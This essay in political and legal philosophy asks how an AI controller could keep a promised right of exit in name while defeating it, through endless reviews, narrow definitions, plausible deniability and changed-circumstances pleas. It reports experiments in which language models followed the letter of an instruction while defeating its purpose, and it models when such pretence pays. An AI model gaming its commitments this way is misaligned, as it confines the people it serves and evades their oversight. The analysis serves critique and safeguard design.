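# How a right to exit can be honored in form and defeated in substance

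## What a right to exit protects, and how it can exist in name only

A right to exit entitles a person to choose to end their life, leave a digital world or stop being subject to whoever governs them. Political philosophers have mostly argued about the right to leave churches, ethnic communities and states. The right also arises with a controller, meaning an AI system or AI-run institution that governs people and has promised to let them leave.

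Suppose a woman under such a controller is several centuries old and in good health, and asks to die. The controller agrees, but its rules require a panel to review whether her decision is "free", as the rules define it, and she must wait during the review. The panel asks for more evidence, and the wait starts again. Nobody ever refuses her, yet forty years later she is still alive. No single step looks outrageous, since suicide prevention is a serious aim and a person in crisis deserves time and help, but together the steps leave her with a right she cannot use.

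### Exit when lives have no natural end

Exit can mean death, departure from a digital world or a move out of a governed territory. These forms of exit differ in how much the person needs the controller's cooperation. A person leaving a territory can in principle walk to the border. But if a person's mind runs on the controller's computers, they cannot end or transfer that process alone, so the controller can keep them by doing nothing.

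Death has so far limited how badly exit can fail. People who leave one state only come under another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* points out, and they need a state that will accept them, but no government has held anyone for longer than a lifetime. Without natural death, that limit would disappear. Gizmodo's *Why You Should Fight For Your Right to Die*, an essay by a supporter of radical life extension, argues that some people may have had enough after 500 years or so, and that if restrictive attitudes to assisted dying still prevailed, the state would force them to live on indefinitely.

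Conditions that suit today's patients would not suit a healthy person of 500. The essay argues that, for the present, the law should not deny help to someone who has, among other things, a terminal illness and little chance of benefiting from a cure in the time remaining. If a legislature turned those circumstances into requirements, the 500-year-old could never qualify, however long she waited. She has no terminal illness, and because her remaining time has no limit, a remedy for whatever troubles her might always be on its way.

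### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a firm, organisation or state that is getting worse. People can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to improve things by speaking up (voice). Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, traces this idea of exit to a market model, where dissatisfied customers go elsewhere. Like many critics, she objects to applying the model to cultural communities, whose members are not customers and cannot easily leave.

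For people under a controller, exit and voice support each other. A complaint has more force when the people making it could leave. But exit is a poor replacement for voice, and more drastic exits are worse replacements. In *Rights of Exit*, Green (1998) notes that groups that restrict their members' liberties may tell critics to "love it or leave it". Arguing against the political philosopher Chandran Kukathas, he asks whether leaving a social group is so much less risky than leaving one's state that members need no other rights. Someone whose only way out is death surely does need other rights.

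A right to exit can also be used to excuse harsh rule. The philosopher Michael Otsuka imagines a vast archipelago of different societies. As Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) reports, he suggests that if people had viable alternatives, respect for their choices would require others to accept even an oppressive society as legitimate. Even if he is right, an exit that exists only on paper does not excuse oppression, because his argument depends on the alternatives being viable.

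### One clause, read against its purpose

A model clause might read, "Any person may at any time, by their own free decision, leave permanently, and the controller shall not hinder or penalize them." The people who obtained this promise presumably wanted to be sure that nobody could keep them against their will. Hollowing the promise means keeping to its wording while defeating that purpose, and every term in the clause leaves room for it.

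| Words of the clause | What the bargainers probably meant | A reading that keeps the words |
|---|---|---|
| Any person | Everyone whom the controller governs | Only those on the controller's register of persons, which omits copies (second running or stored instances of someone's mind) |
| At any time | Whenever they decide | They may file a request at any time; the controller acts on it when its review ends |
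| Own free decision | Nobody else decides for them | A decision is free only if no distress, error or outside influence contributed to it |
| Leave permanently | They are gone, and the controller has no further hold on them | They go, but their legal membership or a stored copy of them stays |
| Not hinder or penalize | No obstacle and no punishment | Processing a request is not hindrance, and withdrawing a benefit is not a penalty |

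Governments have made similar moves through ordinary legislation. Zucker recounts that a Canadian statute of 1869 took Indian status away from Indigenous women who married men without it. Women who lost their status also lost their treaty rights, including inheritance rights and permission to live on reserve land. The treaties stayed in force, but the state had changed who could invoke them, and it did not abolish the rule until 1985.

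Like "person", "leave" can be defined in more than one way. Sam (2021), in a dissertation on emigration, treats the right to emigrate as two rights, one to leave the country physically and one to renounce citizenship. A controller could grant only one of these and call it leaving. A penalty can also prevent people from leaving without formally forbidding it. A 1983 article from the Cato Institute mentions the impossibly high fee that Romania then charged people who wanted to emigrate.

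Zucker proposes that exit should come in degrees, from leaving a community altogether to withdrawing from a single practice or tradition. This is a clear improvement for women who would otherwise have to submit or lose everything they know. But a controller could offer partial exits in place of the exit it promised. It might offer the woman who wants to die a quieter district or a long sleep, and record each as an exit.

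### Whether a formal right is enough

A right is formal if no rule forbids its holder to use it, and effective if the holder can in fact use it. Liberal philosophers disagree about whether a free society owes its members only a formal right to leave, and the answer largely determines whether a right to leave can exist in name only.

Kukathas thinks the formal right is enough. He pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities that govern themselves and tolerate one another, and he asks each not to coerce people into staying. He calls the right of exit nothing more or less than "the right to repudiate authority" (quoted in Fagan 2006, *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*), and he considers it inalienable and the individual's only fundamental right. He rejects any further duty to equip people to choose, because many communities do not value personal autonomy and such a duty would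 impose one ideal of life on all of them.

Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, describe Kukathas's example of Fatima, a wife and mother who has no wish to live outside her village. Nobody would stop her if she left. Kukathas considers her free, even if she does not know that she could leave.

Susan Moller Okin took the opposing side in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), arguing that a right of exit must be realistic and that women and girls in many groups lack the capacities that would make it so. On her account, they are therefore not substantively free to leave and do not hold the right on equal terms with men. Zucker writes that such women stand to lose property, custody of their children, and ties with family and friends if they leave.

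Kukathas returned to the question in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013). Martínez Vera (2013), in a Chilean law thesis about his position, *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple*, reports his reply to Okin that bad conditions strengthen the incentive to leave, and that the capacity to leave comes from the incentive. He accepts that people who leave need somewhere to go. The point about incentives is the weakest part of his case, because misery gives someone a reason to go but does not supply money, schooling or a place that will take her in.

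His point about costs is better. Every choice means giving something up, and an employer who raises a worker's pay to keep her gives her more to lose by quitting. It would be absurd to say the employer has wronged her. So a large loss from leaving cannot by itself show that anyone has interfered with the right to leave.

Baccarini and Perhat reply with a counterpart to Fatima named Meliha, who lives in a closed community and finds its treatment of women morally outrageous. She stays because she does not know that other ways of living exist. In a second version she does know, but the journey would probably kill her, and if she survived she would lack the skills to live decently anywhere else. Baccarini and Perhat grant that leaving may involve some sacrifice, but they object that every prospect open to Meliha is miserable because of the community's deliberate policies or practices. This answers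 the employer example rather well, because the pay rise makes staying more attractive without changing the worker's other prospects, whereas Meliha's community has made her alternatives worse.

Fagan describes a further obstacle that neither money nor information would remove. He draws on Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindu communities in the Netherlands, where married women have the same legal opportunity to divorce as anyone else. In Saharso's account, their religion forbids divorce, and a woman who returns to her parents brings disgrace on them. Fagan argues that for some of these women, marriage and community are so much a part of who they are that leaving would mean becoming a different person. He concludes only that nobody may assume people are equally able to leave. He does not claim that culture forms everyone so completely, and he accepts that many people do leave and thrive.

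William Galston's conditions for a meaningful right of exit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, give Okin's side something closer to a checklist:

- knowledge that alternatives exist
- the capacity to assess them
- psychological independence, which includes freedom from brainwashing
- fitness to take part in some other form of life

Ben-Porath (2010) takes a position between the camps. She would keep exit rights narrow, as protections of basic human rights, and add "entrance paths" into the wider society. The wider society would then share the work of helping a person leave, which matters if her own community does not want to help.

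On Kukathas's view, a right to exit can almost never exist in name only. A person has the right whenever nobody coerces her to stay, so ignorance, poverty and fear leave it intact, and anything that does defeat it is coercion, which is an open breach. A controller might like this view but would be wrong to rely on it, because the model clause also forbids hindering or penalizing exit, which is more than Kukathas asks of any community. His examples also concern people who could walk out of a village. A person inside a digital world cannot leave until the controller acts, so a year of review confines her for a year, and even the thinnest version of the right gives grounds to object to that.

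On Okin's view, hollowing is probably common and can happen without anyone intending it. But the view may count too many cases as hollowing. No upbringing equips people equally well for every kind of life. If any shortfall in ability defeated the right, every family and every state would have hollowed it, and the word would no longer identify anything a controller does with its promise.

### A working test

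Without settling that dispute in general, we can ask whether the people who bargained for the clause, if they knew how the controller applies it, would say they had received what they asked for.

The test is whether the bargainers, as they were when they made the agreement, would accept how the right works now. Their descendants may accept less because the controller has taught them to expect less. The bargainers would need to see the practice as well as the rules, including how many people applied, how long they waited and how many left. They would not accept the treatment of the woman who has waited forty years. Most would probably accept a fixed wait of some months, with a doctor who does not answer to the controller, and some might have asked for it themselves. They also would not object if fewer people left because life under the controller had improved.

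Under this test, the disagreement between Okin and Kukathas becomes a question about what the people who bargained for the right wanted. Bargainers who shared Kukathas's outlook could have asked only for a promise not to use force, which would be hard to keep in name only. Those who insisted on the words "hinder or penalize" evidently wanted more than protection from force.

The test has weaknesses. The bargainers may have disagreed, or never have thought about copies of minds. In practice, someone living has to answer on their behalf, very likely the controller. The test works best on flagrant cases and helps little with close ones.

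When a controller openly revokes the right to exit, it breaks its promise in public, and people can protest, resist or at least plan around the loss. When it hollows out the right by obstructing those who try to leave, each applicant meets the obstacle alone and may take it for a problem with her own application.

Justified limits on exit also keep people in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several examples. Parents and other carers who hand over the care of their dependants usually still have to pay towards it, and most countries do not let children leave school before a certain age. The bargainers could accept such limits without feeling cheated, because each rests on a reason they could have heard and agreed to in advance, and each ends when its reason no longer applies, as compulsory schooling does when a child grows up. The waiting period in the woman's case began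 for a similar reason, to find out whether her wish would last, but the controller kept waiting after it had lasted.

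## Why a controller would keep the wording of a promise it wants to escape

It is not obvious why a controller that can defeat the right to exit would bother with panels and definitions. It might seem strong enough to abolish the right by announcing that nobody can leave any more, which would avoid forty years of hearings about one woman.

Research on loopholes gives this objection some support. Psychologists use the word for cases in which someone understands a request but deliberately acts on another reading that the words allow. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that people do this most often to their equals and superiors. It opens with a Cossack cavalry unit whose officers ordered it to block a march by mill workers in Russia in 1917. The riders lined up their horses and then sat still while the marchers ducked under the animals and walked on. The riders were unwilling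 to obey and could not safely disobey, a problem that a ruler whom nobody can punish does not have.

But the objection considers only the controller's power over the person who wants to leave. The controller may have other reasons not to refuse openly. It may need the approval of other agents or of its own subjects, or its design may tie it to the text of the promise. It may also sincerely believe that it is keeping the promise, and so see nothing to revoke. A controller with none of these reasons would probably just abolish the right.

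### A controller that needs approval

Almost all rulers need something from others. A controller may trade with other controllers that watch whether it keeps its word. It may want residents to work and report problems honestly, or outsiders to move in. If it openly revoked the right to exit, all of them would learn at once that it keeps its promises only as long as they suit it.

Experiments on how people judge loopholes give a rough idea of how much blame a controller could avoid. In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) asked 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. The researchers then gave 55 adults short stories in which a child complies with a parent's request, refuses it or finds a loophole. In one loophole, a child told to put the tablet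 down lays it on the table and keeps watching. The adults expected a loophole to get the child into less trouble than refusal, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A pilot with 20 children found a difference in the same direction.

Keeping someone who wants to leave is more serious than watching a tablet. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) tested whether loopholes still reduce blame when the behaviour is morally wrong. They asked 360 adults to rate, from 0 to 10, how much trouble they expected a person to get into. In neutral stories, participants expected a loophole to lead to about 1.1 points less trouble than refusal. In one of the moral stories, Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch, and a friend tells him to put it back. Finn uses a loophole by putting it back and taking a different one. Across the moral stories, the difference shrank to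 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When another 150 people compared the two responses directly, they still tended to consider refusal worse, though by less in the moral stories than in the neutral ones.

So a controller that openly exploited the wording of an exit clause might still get most of the blame. However, the participants knew what Finn had done, whereas someone watching an exit review sees a panel ask for more evidence and has to guess whether the panel is honest. That uncertainty protects the controller. Bridgers and colleagues point out that plausible deniability disappears once both sides know that the listener understood the request.

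People sometimes keep up a pretence even when others see through it. MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, an article on the philosopher Sam Berstler's account of open deception, describes a hypothetical company meeting after an employee named Brad has let information reach a competitor. A colleague looks pointedly at him and says that nobody there would ever dream of such a thing. Those who know what Brad did will understand her, but she hasn't accused anyone. Other controllers might likewise avoid saying that an exit right is hollow, especially if they would rather not quarrel over it or have hollow promises of their own.

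Parece and colleagues also describe a survey by Hannikainen and others (2022) in which people blamed those who kept the letter of a law but violated its spirit, yet said the law had not been broken. A controller could benefit from this distinction if its treaties with other powers impose sanctions only for a breach, because general disapproval would not trigger them.

### Choosing between compliance, a loophole and refusal

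Bridgers and colleagues sketch a computational account of how someone finds a loophole. They start from the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a listener works out what a sentence means by considering what a speaker would have wanted to convey with it. Ordinarily the listener then plans an action that serves that meaning. If the plan looks bad for the listener, he or she may begin what Bridgers and colleagues call a "loophole search", returning to the possible meanings and weighing each by how useful it would be as well as how likely it is.

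Suppose a controller puts a 95% probability on "at any time" meaning that people leave when they decide to, and 5% on it meaning that they may file a request whenever they like. If it scores each reading by multiplying its probability by its usefulness, the second wins once it is more than 19 times as useful to the controller as the first. The controller then acts on the second reading even though it still thinks the first is far more likely to be what the bargainers meant.

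The controller then has to decide whether acting on that reading is worthwhile. Consider a simplified version of the choice, with invented numbers. Keeping the woman who wants to die is worth 10 to the controller, but refusing her openly would lose it 15 in trade and cooperation. Running an endless review would reduce its gain by 1. There is a 60% chance that outsiders believe the review is honest, and a 40% chance that they treat it as a refusal and the controller loses the full 15. Letting her go is worth 0, refusing her openly is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and the endless review is worth 10 − 1 − (0.4 × 15) = 3 on average, so the controller chooses the review.

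| Situation | Let her leave | Endless review | Open refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal costs 15, and outsiders believe the review with a 60% chance | 0 | 3 | −5 |
| Refusal costs 15, and outsiders believe the review with a 20% chance | 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Refusal costs 1, and outsiders believe the review with a 60% chance | 0 | 8.6 | 9 |

When outsiders are harder to fool, the controller does best to let her go. It refuses openly, as the objection predicts, only when it would lose very little by refusing. The review is better for the controller than refusal whenever the loss from refusing, multiplied by the chance that outsiders believe the review, exceeds the loss from running it. If that chance is 60% and running the review means a loss of 1, the review is better once the loss from refusing exceeds about 1.67.

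I think the objection goes wrong because, as a controller grows stronger, pretence becomes easier for it even as others can do less to punish it. An AI that can conduct a million hearings with almost no effort needs only a slight reason to prefer them to openly breaking its promise.

The account also allows a listener to care about what the speaker wants. If respecting the woman's decision were worth 4 to the controller, it would let her leave in the first situation, because 4 is more than the 3 it gets from the review. This fits people's expectations. *Loopholes* reports that they consider a loophole most likely when the two sides' goals conflict and refusing would have bad consequences.

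### A controller whose design ties it to the text

A controller might keep the wording even if nobody were watching. Its builders may have trained it never to violate the clause but failed to make it want what the bargainers wanted. It would then treat the words as a limit and look for the best result it could get within them.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, put language models in roughly this position. They gave a model control of a robotic system holding objects such as pencils or gold rings. They told it to keep as many as possible, but that it must give objects away on request. A user then asked for "some". Handing over one object arguably satisfies the request, though hardly anyone who asks for some gold rings wants only one.

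The stock ranged from 10 objects to 10,000. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, about two thirds. Gemini-2.0-Flash also gave one, even when it had 10,000. The researchers checked separately whether the models understood the request, leaving out the instruction to keep as much as possible. Both models always answered that the user wanted more than one. In one explanation, Llama wrote that "some" was ambiguous and that it had chosen the smallest quantity that would satisfy the user. Choi and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model really reached its answer.

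By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Qwen models and the versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave more than one object, and most of them gave more when they had more. But Claude exploited a different ambiguity more than any other model. In a card game, a scoring rule of the form "A and B or C" could be grouped in two ways, and the researchers paired each case with one in which the payoffs were reversed. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that stuck to one grouping would average 50, and one that always picked the more profitable grouping would score 100. Claude averaged 69.8, Gemini 59.7 and GPT-4o 55.3. When the rule allowed only one answer, all three followed it at least 93% of the time.

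That makes it risky to clear a controller based on one test. A controller that interprets "at any time" generously might still interpret "penalize" in its own favor.

Choi and colleagues gave the models 36 everyday stories, each in versions where the request came from a superior, an equal or a subordinate. People's use of loopholes depends on who is asking, but the models showed no consistent pattern. This bears on the objection because the human tendency for superiors to do without loopholes may not carry over to an AI controller. The evidence is thin, though, since every exchange ended with the model's answer, without showing the model how anyone reacted.

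All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are no guide to what current systems would do. The experiment shows that some models could follow the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose. It doesn't test whether a controller would come to want to keep people, because the prompt created the conflict by telling each model to hold on to its objects.

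### A controller that believes its own reading

The panel in the woman's case may be honest. Each extension could come from a worry that her wish reflects temporary despair, and suicide prevention gives good grounds for that worry. Such a controller would deny that it was escaping its promise, and would say that the bargainers would have wanted the same review if they had known what it knows about regret.

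Something similar happened when Choi and colleagues asked models to act as a "helpful tax agent" and apply an ambiguous tax law. They also asked which rate the government would prefer the client to pay. Llama-3.1-70B named the higher rate only 7% of the time, and Qwen-2.5-72B only 4%. Models argued that high taxes encourage avoidance and discourage production, and some cited the Laffer curve, the idea that beyond a certain point higher rates bring in less revenue. Qwen-2.5-72B also went furthest in choosing the lower rate for its client, so it combined the reading that suited its task with a belief that the government wanted the same thing.

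The belief and the reading did not always match. Qwen-2.5-14B usually said that the government wanted the higher rate, but still favoured the lower one for its client. We also can't tell from the figures whether the belief led to the reading or the task led to the belief. A controller may be unable to tell this even about itself. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by a reader under his post *More Random Hypocrisy*, favours the view that people are often "designed to be hypocritical", appearing to support social norms while evading them. If he is right about people, training that rewarded an AI for looking faithful while it pursued other goals might have a similar effect, and the AI's sincerity would then be poor evidence that it had kept the promise.

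Sincerity also makes the problem harder to correct. Publicity can embarrass a controller that cares about its reputation, but a sincere one might proudly publish its figures as proof of how many people it had saved. Evidence that the woman's wish is settled should change its mind, but the controller also decides what counts as evidence. This is a major reason to have interpreters who are independent of the controller.

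### Cases that no text covers

Even an honest controller has to decide cases that nobody foresaw. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart made such cases central to their theory of ownership in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). Every contract is incomplete because listing everything that might happen is impossible or very expensive. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as holding the "residual rights of control", meaning the right to decide every use of the asset that the contract has not assigned to someone else.

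Suppose a baker rents an oven under a contract that fixes the rent but does not mention fuel. If the town's gas supply ends, the owner decides whether to convert the oven, and can demand a share of the baker's profits for agreeing. A baker who foresees this will spend less on building up her trade. Control over what a contract leaves out therefore affects how far people are willing to depend on it, even if the omission never matters.

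The exit clause has gaps of this kind. For example, it does not define what a person may take when she leaves. If a resident of a digital world asks to take the memories she shares with a husband who is staying and who objects, whoever runs the computers will decide. She can try to bargain, but if the talks fail she stays, which suits a controller that wants to keep her. Residents who foresee this may keep something outside the controller's domain, perhaps property or a working body.

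The controller's position is stronger than the oven owner's. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the parties can rely on the terms they wrote down and can choose at the outset who will hold the residual rights. A controller that interprets its own promise decides which cases the promise leaves uncovered, as well as what happens in them. It can rule that "hinder" does not cover a fifth request for evidence, and that the matter is therefore its own to decide. A longer text would settle some disputes in advance, but it would also give the controller more words to interpret.

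### Loopholes that better wording would not close

*Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, by the legal scholar Leo Katz, offers three counterexamples to the usual explanation of loopholes. That explanation, which Katz calls the mismatch theory, is that lawmakers cannot make their words match their purpose exactly, and clever people exploit the difference.

Devout people find ways around religious commandments. Jews who may not turn on a light on the Sabbath have hired a gentile to do it. The mismatch theory implies that they are exploiting God's failure to draft his commandments properly, but they clearly don't see it that way. Katz's next case is from Poland in the early 1980s, where people protested against the suppression of the trade union Solidarity by strolling along the main promenade with their hats on backwards during the official news broadcast. The government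 did not know how to stop them, although no rule of law restrained it. Finally, Katz finds it easier to mislead someone than to lie outright, even when no law forbids either.

I doubt that these examples refute the mismatch theory for written promises, since a badly drafted clause can let someone defeat its purpose. But they help answer the objection about power. No court enforced the form in either case. Katz keeps to a form because breaking it would trouble him, and the Polish authorities hesitated to punish an act that looked innocent.

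Katz's own explanation starts from voting. In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), he uses Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, to argue that every reasonably good voting rule is open to agenda manipulation, where someone gets the outcome they want by arranging the order of the votes. In *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, he argues that legal decisions combine several criteria into a master ranking much as voting rules do, so versions of the voting paradoxes arise in law too.

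A panel reviewing the woman's request might weigh three considerations, each of which ranks the options differently.

| Consideration | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own decision | Leave now | Wait a year | Stay |
| Protection from a rash choice | Wait a year | Stay | Leave now |
| The interests of people who depend on her | Stay | Leave now | Wait a year |

Her dependants would like her to stay, but they prefer a prompt departure to a year of uncertainty. Suppose the panel compares two options at a time and picks whichever does better on at least two considerations. Leaving now beats waiting, waiting beats staying, and staying beats leaving now. If the panel first compares leaving now with waiting, leaving now wins but then loses to staying, so she stays. If it first compares waiting with staying, waiting wins but then loses to leaving now, so she goes. The panel can therefore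 get the result it prefers by choosing the order, even if it answers every question honestly and reads the clause correctly.

In *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind It* (2023), Katz and Sandroni offer a proof that all reasonable legal systems are highly manipulable through open schemes that involve no lies and break no laws. They also argue that rules against evasion can have only limited success. If that holds for exit promises, redrafting a promise cannot make it safe from evasion.

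The model clause is less exposed to cycles than most laws because it names only one consideration, the person's own free decision, and a single ranking cannot produce a cycle. The panel creates one by bringing in the other two considerations, most likely through how it interprets the word "free". The bargainers could also object without a theory of loopholes, since they would hardly accept that the woman must stay because a panel took its questions in a convenient order.

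Applicants can exploit form as well. Katz describes a lawyer whose client is visiting the United States from a brutal dictatorship and wants to stay. The lawyer suggests that he speak out against the regime so that he would face persecution at home and qualify for asylum. That client works with rules he can study in advance, but a controller that runs its own reviews can choose the order of questions after it sees who is asking to leave.

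## Changed circumstances: the promise was made for a different world

The right to exit applies "at any time", so a controller can hardly claim that it has expired. It could instead claim that the world in which people agreed to it no longer exists. Suppose the bargainers expected to die by about ninety. Two centuries after the agreement, the controller ends ageing, and eight centuries after that, a healthy resident asks to die. The controller replies that the bargainers were thinking of people who would lose a few decades at most by leaving, whereas she would lose an unlimited future, and that nobody ever promised to allow that.

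Lawyers call this plea *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing thus". It is an exception to the ordinary rule that parties must keep their agreements. If they made a promise on the understanding that certain conditions would continue, a fundamental change in those conditions can release them. A controller's promise to its residents may not be a treaty, but the requirements that states have accepted for the plea are a good test of the controller's argument.

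### The conditions in Article 62

Article 62 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the modern version of the doctrine. Its drafters worded it as a prohibition with an exception. A party may not rely on a change of circumstances to end a treaty or withdraw from it unless all of these conditions hold:

- The change is fundamental, compared with how things stood when the parties made the treaty.
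- The parties did not foresee it.
- The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of what the parties still have to do under the treaty.

Even then, a party cannot use the plea against a treaty that establishes a boundary. It also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach of the treaty or of another international obligation it owes to another party. A party that meets the conditions may suspend the treaty instead of ending it.

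Under Article 45, a state also loses the plea if, after learning the facts, it agrees that the treaty remains in force or behaves as if it does.

### Iceland and Hungary

Both of the best-known attempts to use the plea failed. The International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case* (1973) grew out of a 1961 settlement between Britain and Iceland. Britain accepted an Icelandic fishing zone of 12 nautical miles. Iceland, which hoped to extend the zone, agreed to give six months' notice of any extension and to let either side take a dispute over it to the Court. Ten years later Iceland announced an extension to 50 miles, and Britain sued. Iceland refused to appear. It wrote that the agreement had ended, citing "changed circumstances" caused by the growing exploitation of the fish around its coast.

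The International Court of Justice ruled in 1973, by fourteen votes to one, that it could hear the case. Iceland's plea could succeed only if the change had turned performance into something essentially different from what Iceland had undertaken. Iceland's obligation was to let the Court examine disputes about its fishing limits, and bigger catches did not make that obligation any heavier. The Court therefore did not decide at that stage whether fishing had changed as much as Iceland claimed.

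Iceland's prime minister had also told parliament that his country would probably not have made the agreement if it had known how the law on fishing limits would develop. By 1971 many states claimed 12 miles, so Iceland seemed to have made a concession in return for a limit it could now have had without one. The judges accepted that Iceland's motive might have disappeared. But they found that the agreement was also meant to provide a way of settling later claims, and that Iceland, having enjoyed its benefits for a decade, still had to meet its own obligations.

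Hungary fared no better in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of locks and power plants on the Danube. After fierce criticism at home, Hungary suspended work in 1989, then abandoned its part at Nagymaros, and in May 1992 gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. It cited the political upheaval since 1977, the project's falling profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law.

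The judges found none of these changes sufficient. Politics had mattered in 1977, but the treaty was about energy, flood control and navigation, and the old political order was not an essential basis of the parties' consent. The project might have become less profitable, but not enough to transform what the parties had to do. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had articles allowing the parties to adapt the works to it. By eleven votes to four, the Court found that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty.

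Hungary argued separately that the joint investment had become impossible. The Court answered that if it had, this was originally because Hungary had not carried out most of its share of the works. The Convention does not let a party invoke an impossibility caused by its own breach.

### A request after a thousand years

The end of ageing is surely a fundamental change, so the controller meets the first condition. Whether the bargainers foresaw it depends on when they made the agreement and what they discussed. People who negotiate with a powerful AI have probably considered that it might extend their lives, perhaps to the 500 years that Gizmodo's essayist imagined. If the bargainers chose "at any time" with such long lives in mind, the woman's request is exactly the kind they expected, just as Britain and Iceland had expected a dispute like theirs.

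The controller might do better with the third condition. It can say, perhaps truthfully, that it would never have made the promise if it had known that people would stop dying. But Iceland's prime minister made much the same argument, and the judges considered the purpose of the whole agreement rather than one side's motive. The bargainers wanted a guarantee that nobody could keep them against their will, and they would have had even more reason to insist on it once natural death no longer limited how long they could be kept.

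The plea fails most clearly on the fourth condition. The controller measures the change by how much the woman would lose, but Article 62 measures it by how much the party making the plea still has to do. The controller has to do no more to let someone leave at 900 than at 60. It could reply that the act has become graver, because it would be taking part in the loss of thousands of years of life. I think this reply has some merit. It is a good reason to take more care in finding out whether her wish is settled and to offer more help to someone in distress, but a poor reason to refuse a person whose wish has lasted, because the years are hers and the clause leaves the decision to her.

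The history of the agreement also counts against the controller. If it kept letting people leave for eight centuries after it ended ageing, it treated the promise as binding while knowing about the change. A state that did this would have lost the right to plead changed circumstances. And if people accepted the controller's rule in return for the right to exit, it has benefited from their side of the bargain for a thousand years, much as Iceland benefited from its 12-mile fishing limit.

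Iceland also argued that a promise without an end date cannot be permanent. The Court replied that Britain's right to sue would last as long as Iceland might try to extend its limits, which was up to Iceland. In the same way, the right to exit can last as long as the controller governs anyone, and the controller can end the promise by giving up its power over the people who hold that right.

### A controller that causes the change

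States seldom control the circumstances that affect their treaties. For example, Iceland did not invent the modern trawler, and Hungary did not bring about the political changes of 1989 alone. But a controller that has governed a society for a thousand years will have shaped nearly everything in it, including most of the changes it might later cite as reasons not to keep its promise.

The rule about a party's own breach covers only part of this problem. Suppose that in the year 300 the controller breaks the exit clause by destroying the settlements where people who left used to go. In the year 1000 it announces that nobody can leave because there is nowhere to go. This is close to Hungary's position, and the rule bars this excuse. But suppose the controller breaks no promise. It links its residents' minds because they enjoy the company and think better that way. After some generations each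 mind relies on the others, and cutting one out would injure a dozen people. The controller then says that circumstances have changed and that it can no longer allow exit on the old terms.

Article 62 does not prevent this, because its exclusion depends on a breach and the controller can argue that linking minds hindered nobody at the time. The controller need not have planned the result. If it prefers, at each step, arrangements that make people harder to remove, it will end up with a sincere argument for keeping them.

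A promise of exit therefore needs a stricter rule than treaties have. One possible rule is that a controller may never use a change it caused, lawfully or not, as grounds for reducing the right. The controller could still cure ageing or link minds, but it would have to do so knowing that people could still leave afterwards, which might lead it to build links that can be disconnected safely.

The rule looks too harsh if the controller really has created a world in which one person's immediate departure would injure twelve others, who should not suffer for its mistake. But the danger to them justifies only a delay while the controller separates the minds safely, at its own expense and as quickly as it can. In the Danube case, the Court similarly kept the treaty in force without ordering the two states to build everything in the 1977 plan. It told them to negotiate in good faith over how to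 achieve the treaty's objectives in the situation they now faced.

### A clause that kept its words and lost some of its force

Iceland and Hungary both declared that their agreements had ended. A controller that wants to keep the letter of its promise would prefer instead to leave the clause in place and have it mean less. An American case from the Great Depression is a respectable precedent for this.

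The US Constitution forbids any state to pass a "law impairing the obligation of contracts". In 1933 Minnesota passed a law that let courts give homeowners more time to buy back their property after foreclosure. The Blaisdells, a married couple, lived in three rooms of a fourteen-room house in Minneapolis and offered the others for rent. After they fell behind on their mortgage, the lender foreclosed in May 1932 and bought the house for $3,700.98, the full amount of the debt. They had one year to buy it back but could not find a new loan. A court extended the period by two years, to 1 May 1935, provided they paid $40 a month, the rental value of the house. The lender objected that the law impaired its contract.

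The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1934 by five votes to four. In the majority opinion (reproduced in FindLaw's *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell*), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that an emergency does not create power but may give a state occasion to use power it already has. He reasoned that every contract implicitly reserves the state's power to protect the vital interests of its people, so the ban on impairing contracts should not be read "with literal exactness like a mathematical formula".

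Hughes gave five reasons why this law was acceptable. The emergency was real, and the law served society as a whole rather than particular individuals. The relief suited the emergency. Its conditions were reasonable, since the debt remained, interest kept accruing and the lender received the rental value while it waited. Finally, the law was temporary. According to Justia's summary, it could not validly outlast the emergency, and courts could always examine whether the emergency still existed.

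Justice Sutherland, in dissent, replied that the framers had written the clause for exactly this situation. After the Revolution, Americans were deep in debt, and states passed laws that suspended debt collection and delayed legal proceedings. The framers meant the clause to stop such laws. Sutherland pointed out that its opponents had understood this. Luther Martin of Maryland voted against it because he thought a government might have a duty to relieve debtors in times of great public calamity, and Martin's side lost. The Supreme Court had struck down an Illinois law of the same kind in 1843, after the financial panic of 1837. Sutherland thought it made no sense to set the clause aside because of the same conditions that had produced it.

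He also thought Hughes's distinction between creating power and providing an occasion to use it was empty. A restriction ends up looser whether an emergency loosens it directly or only provides an occasion for loosening it.

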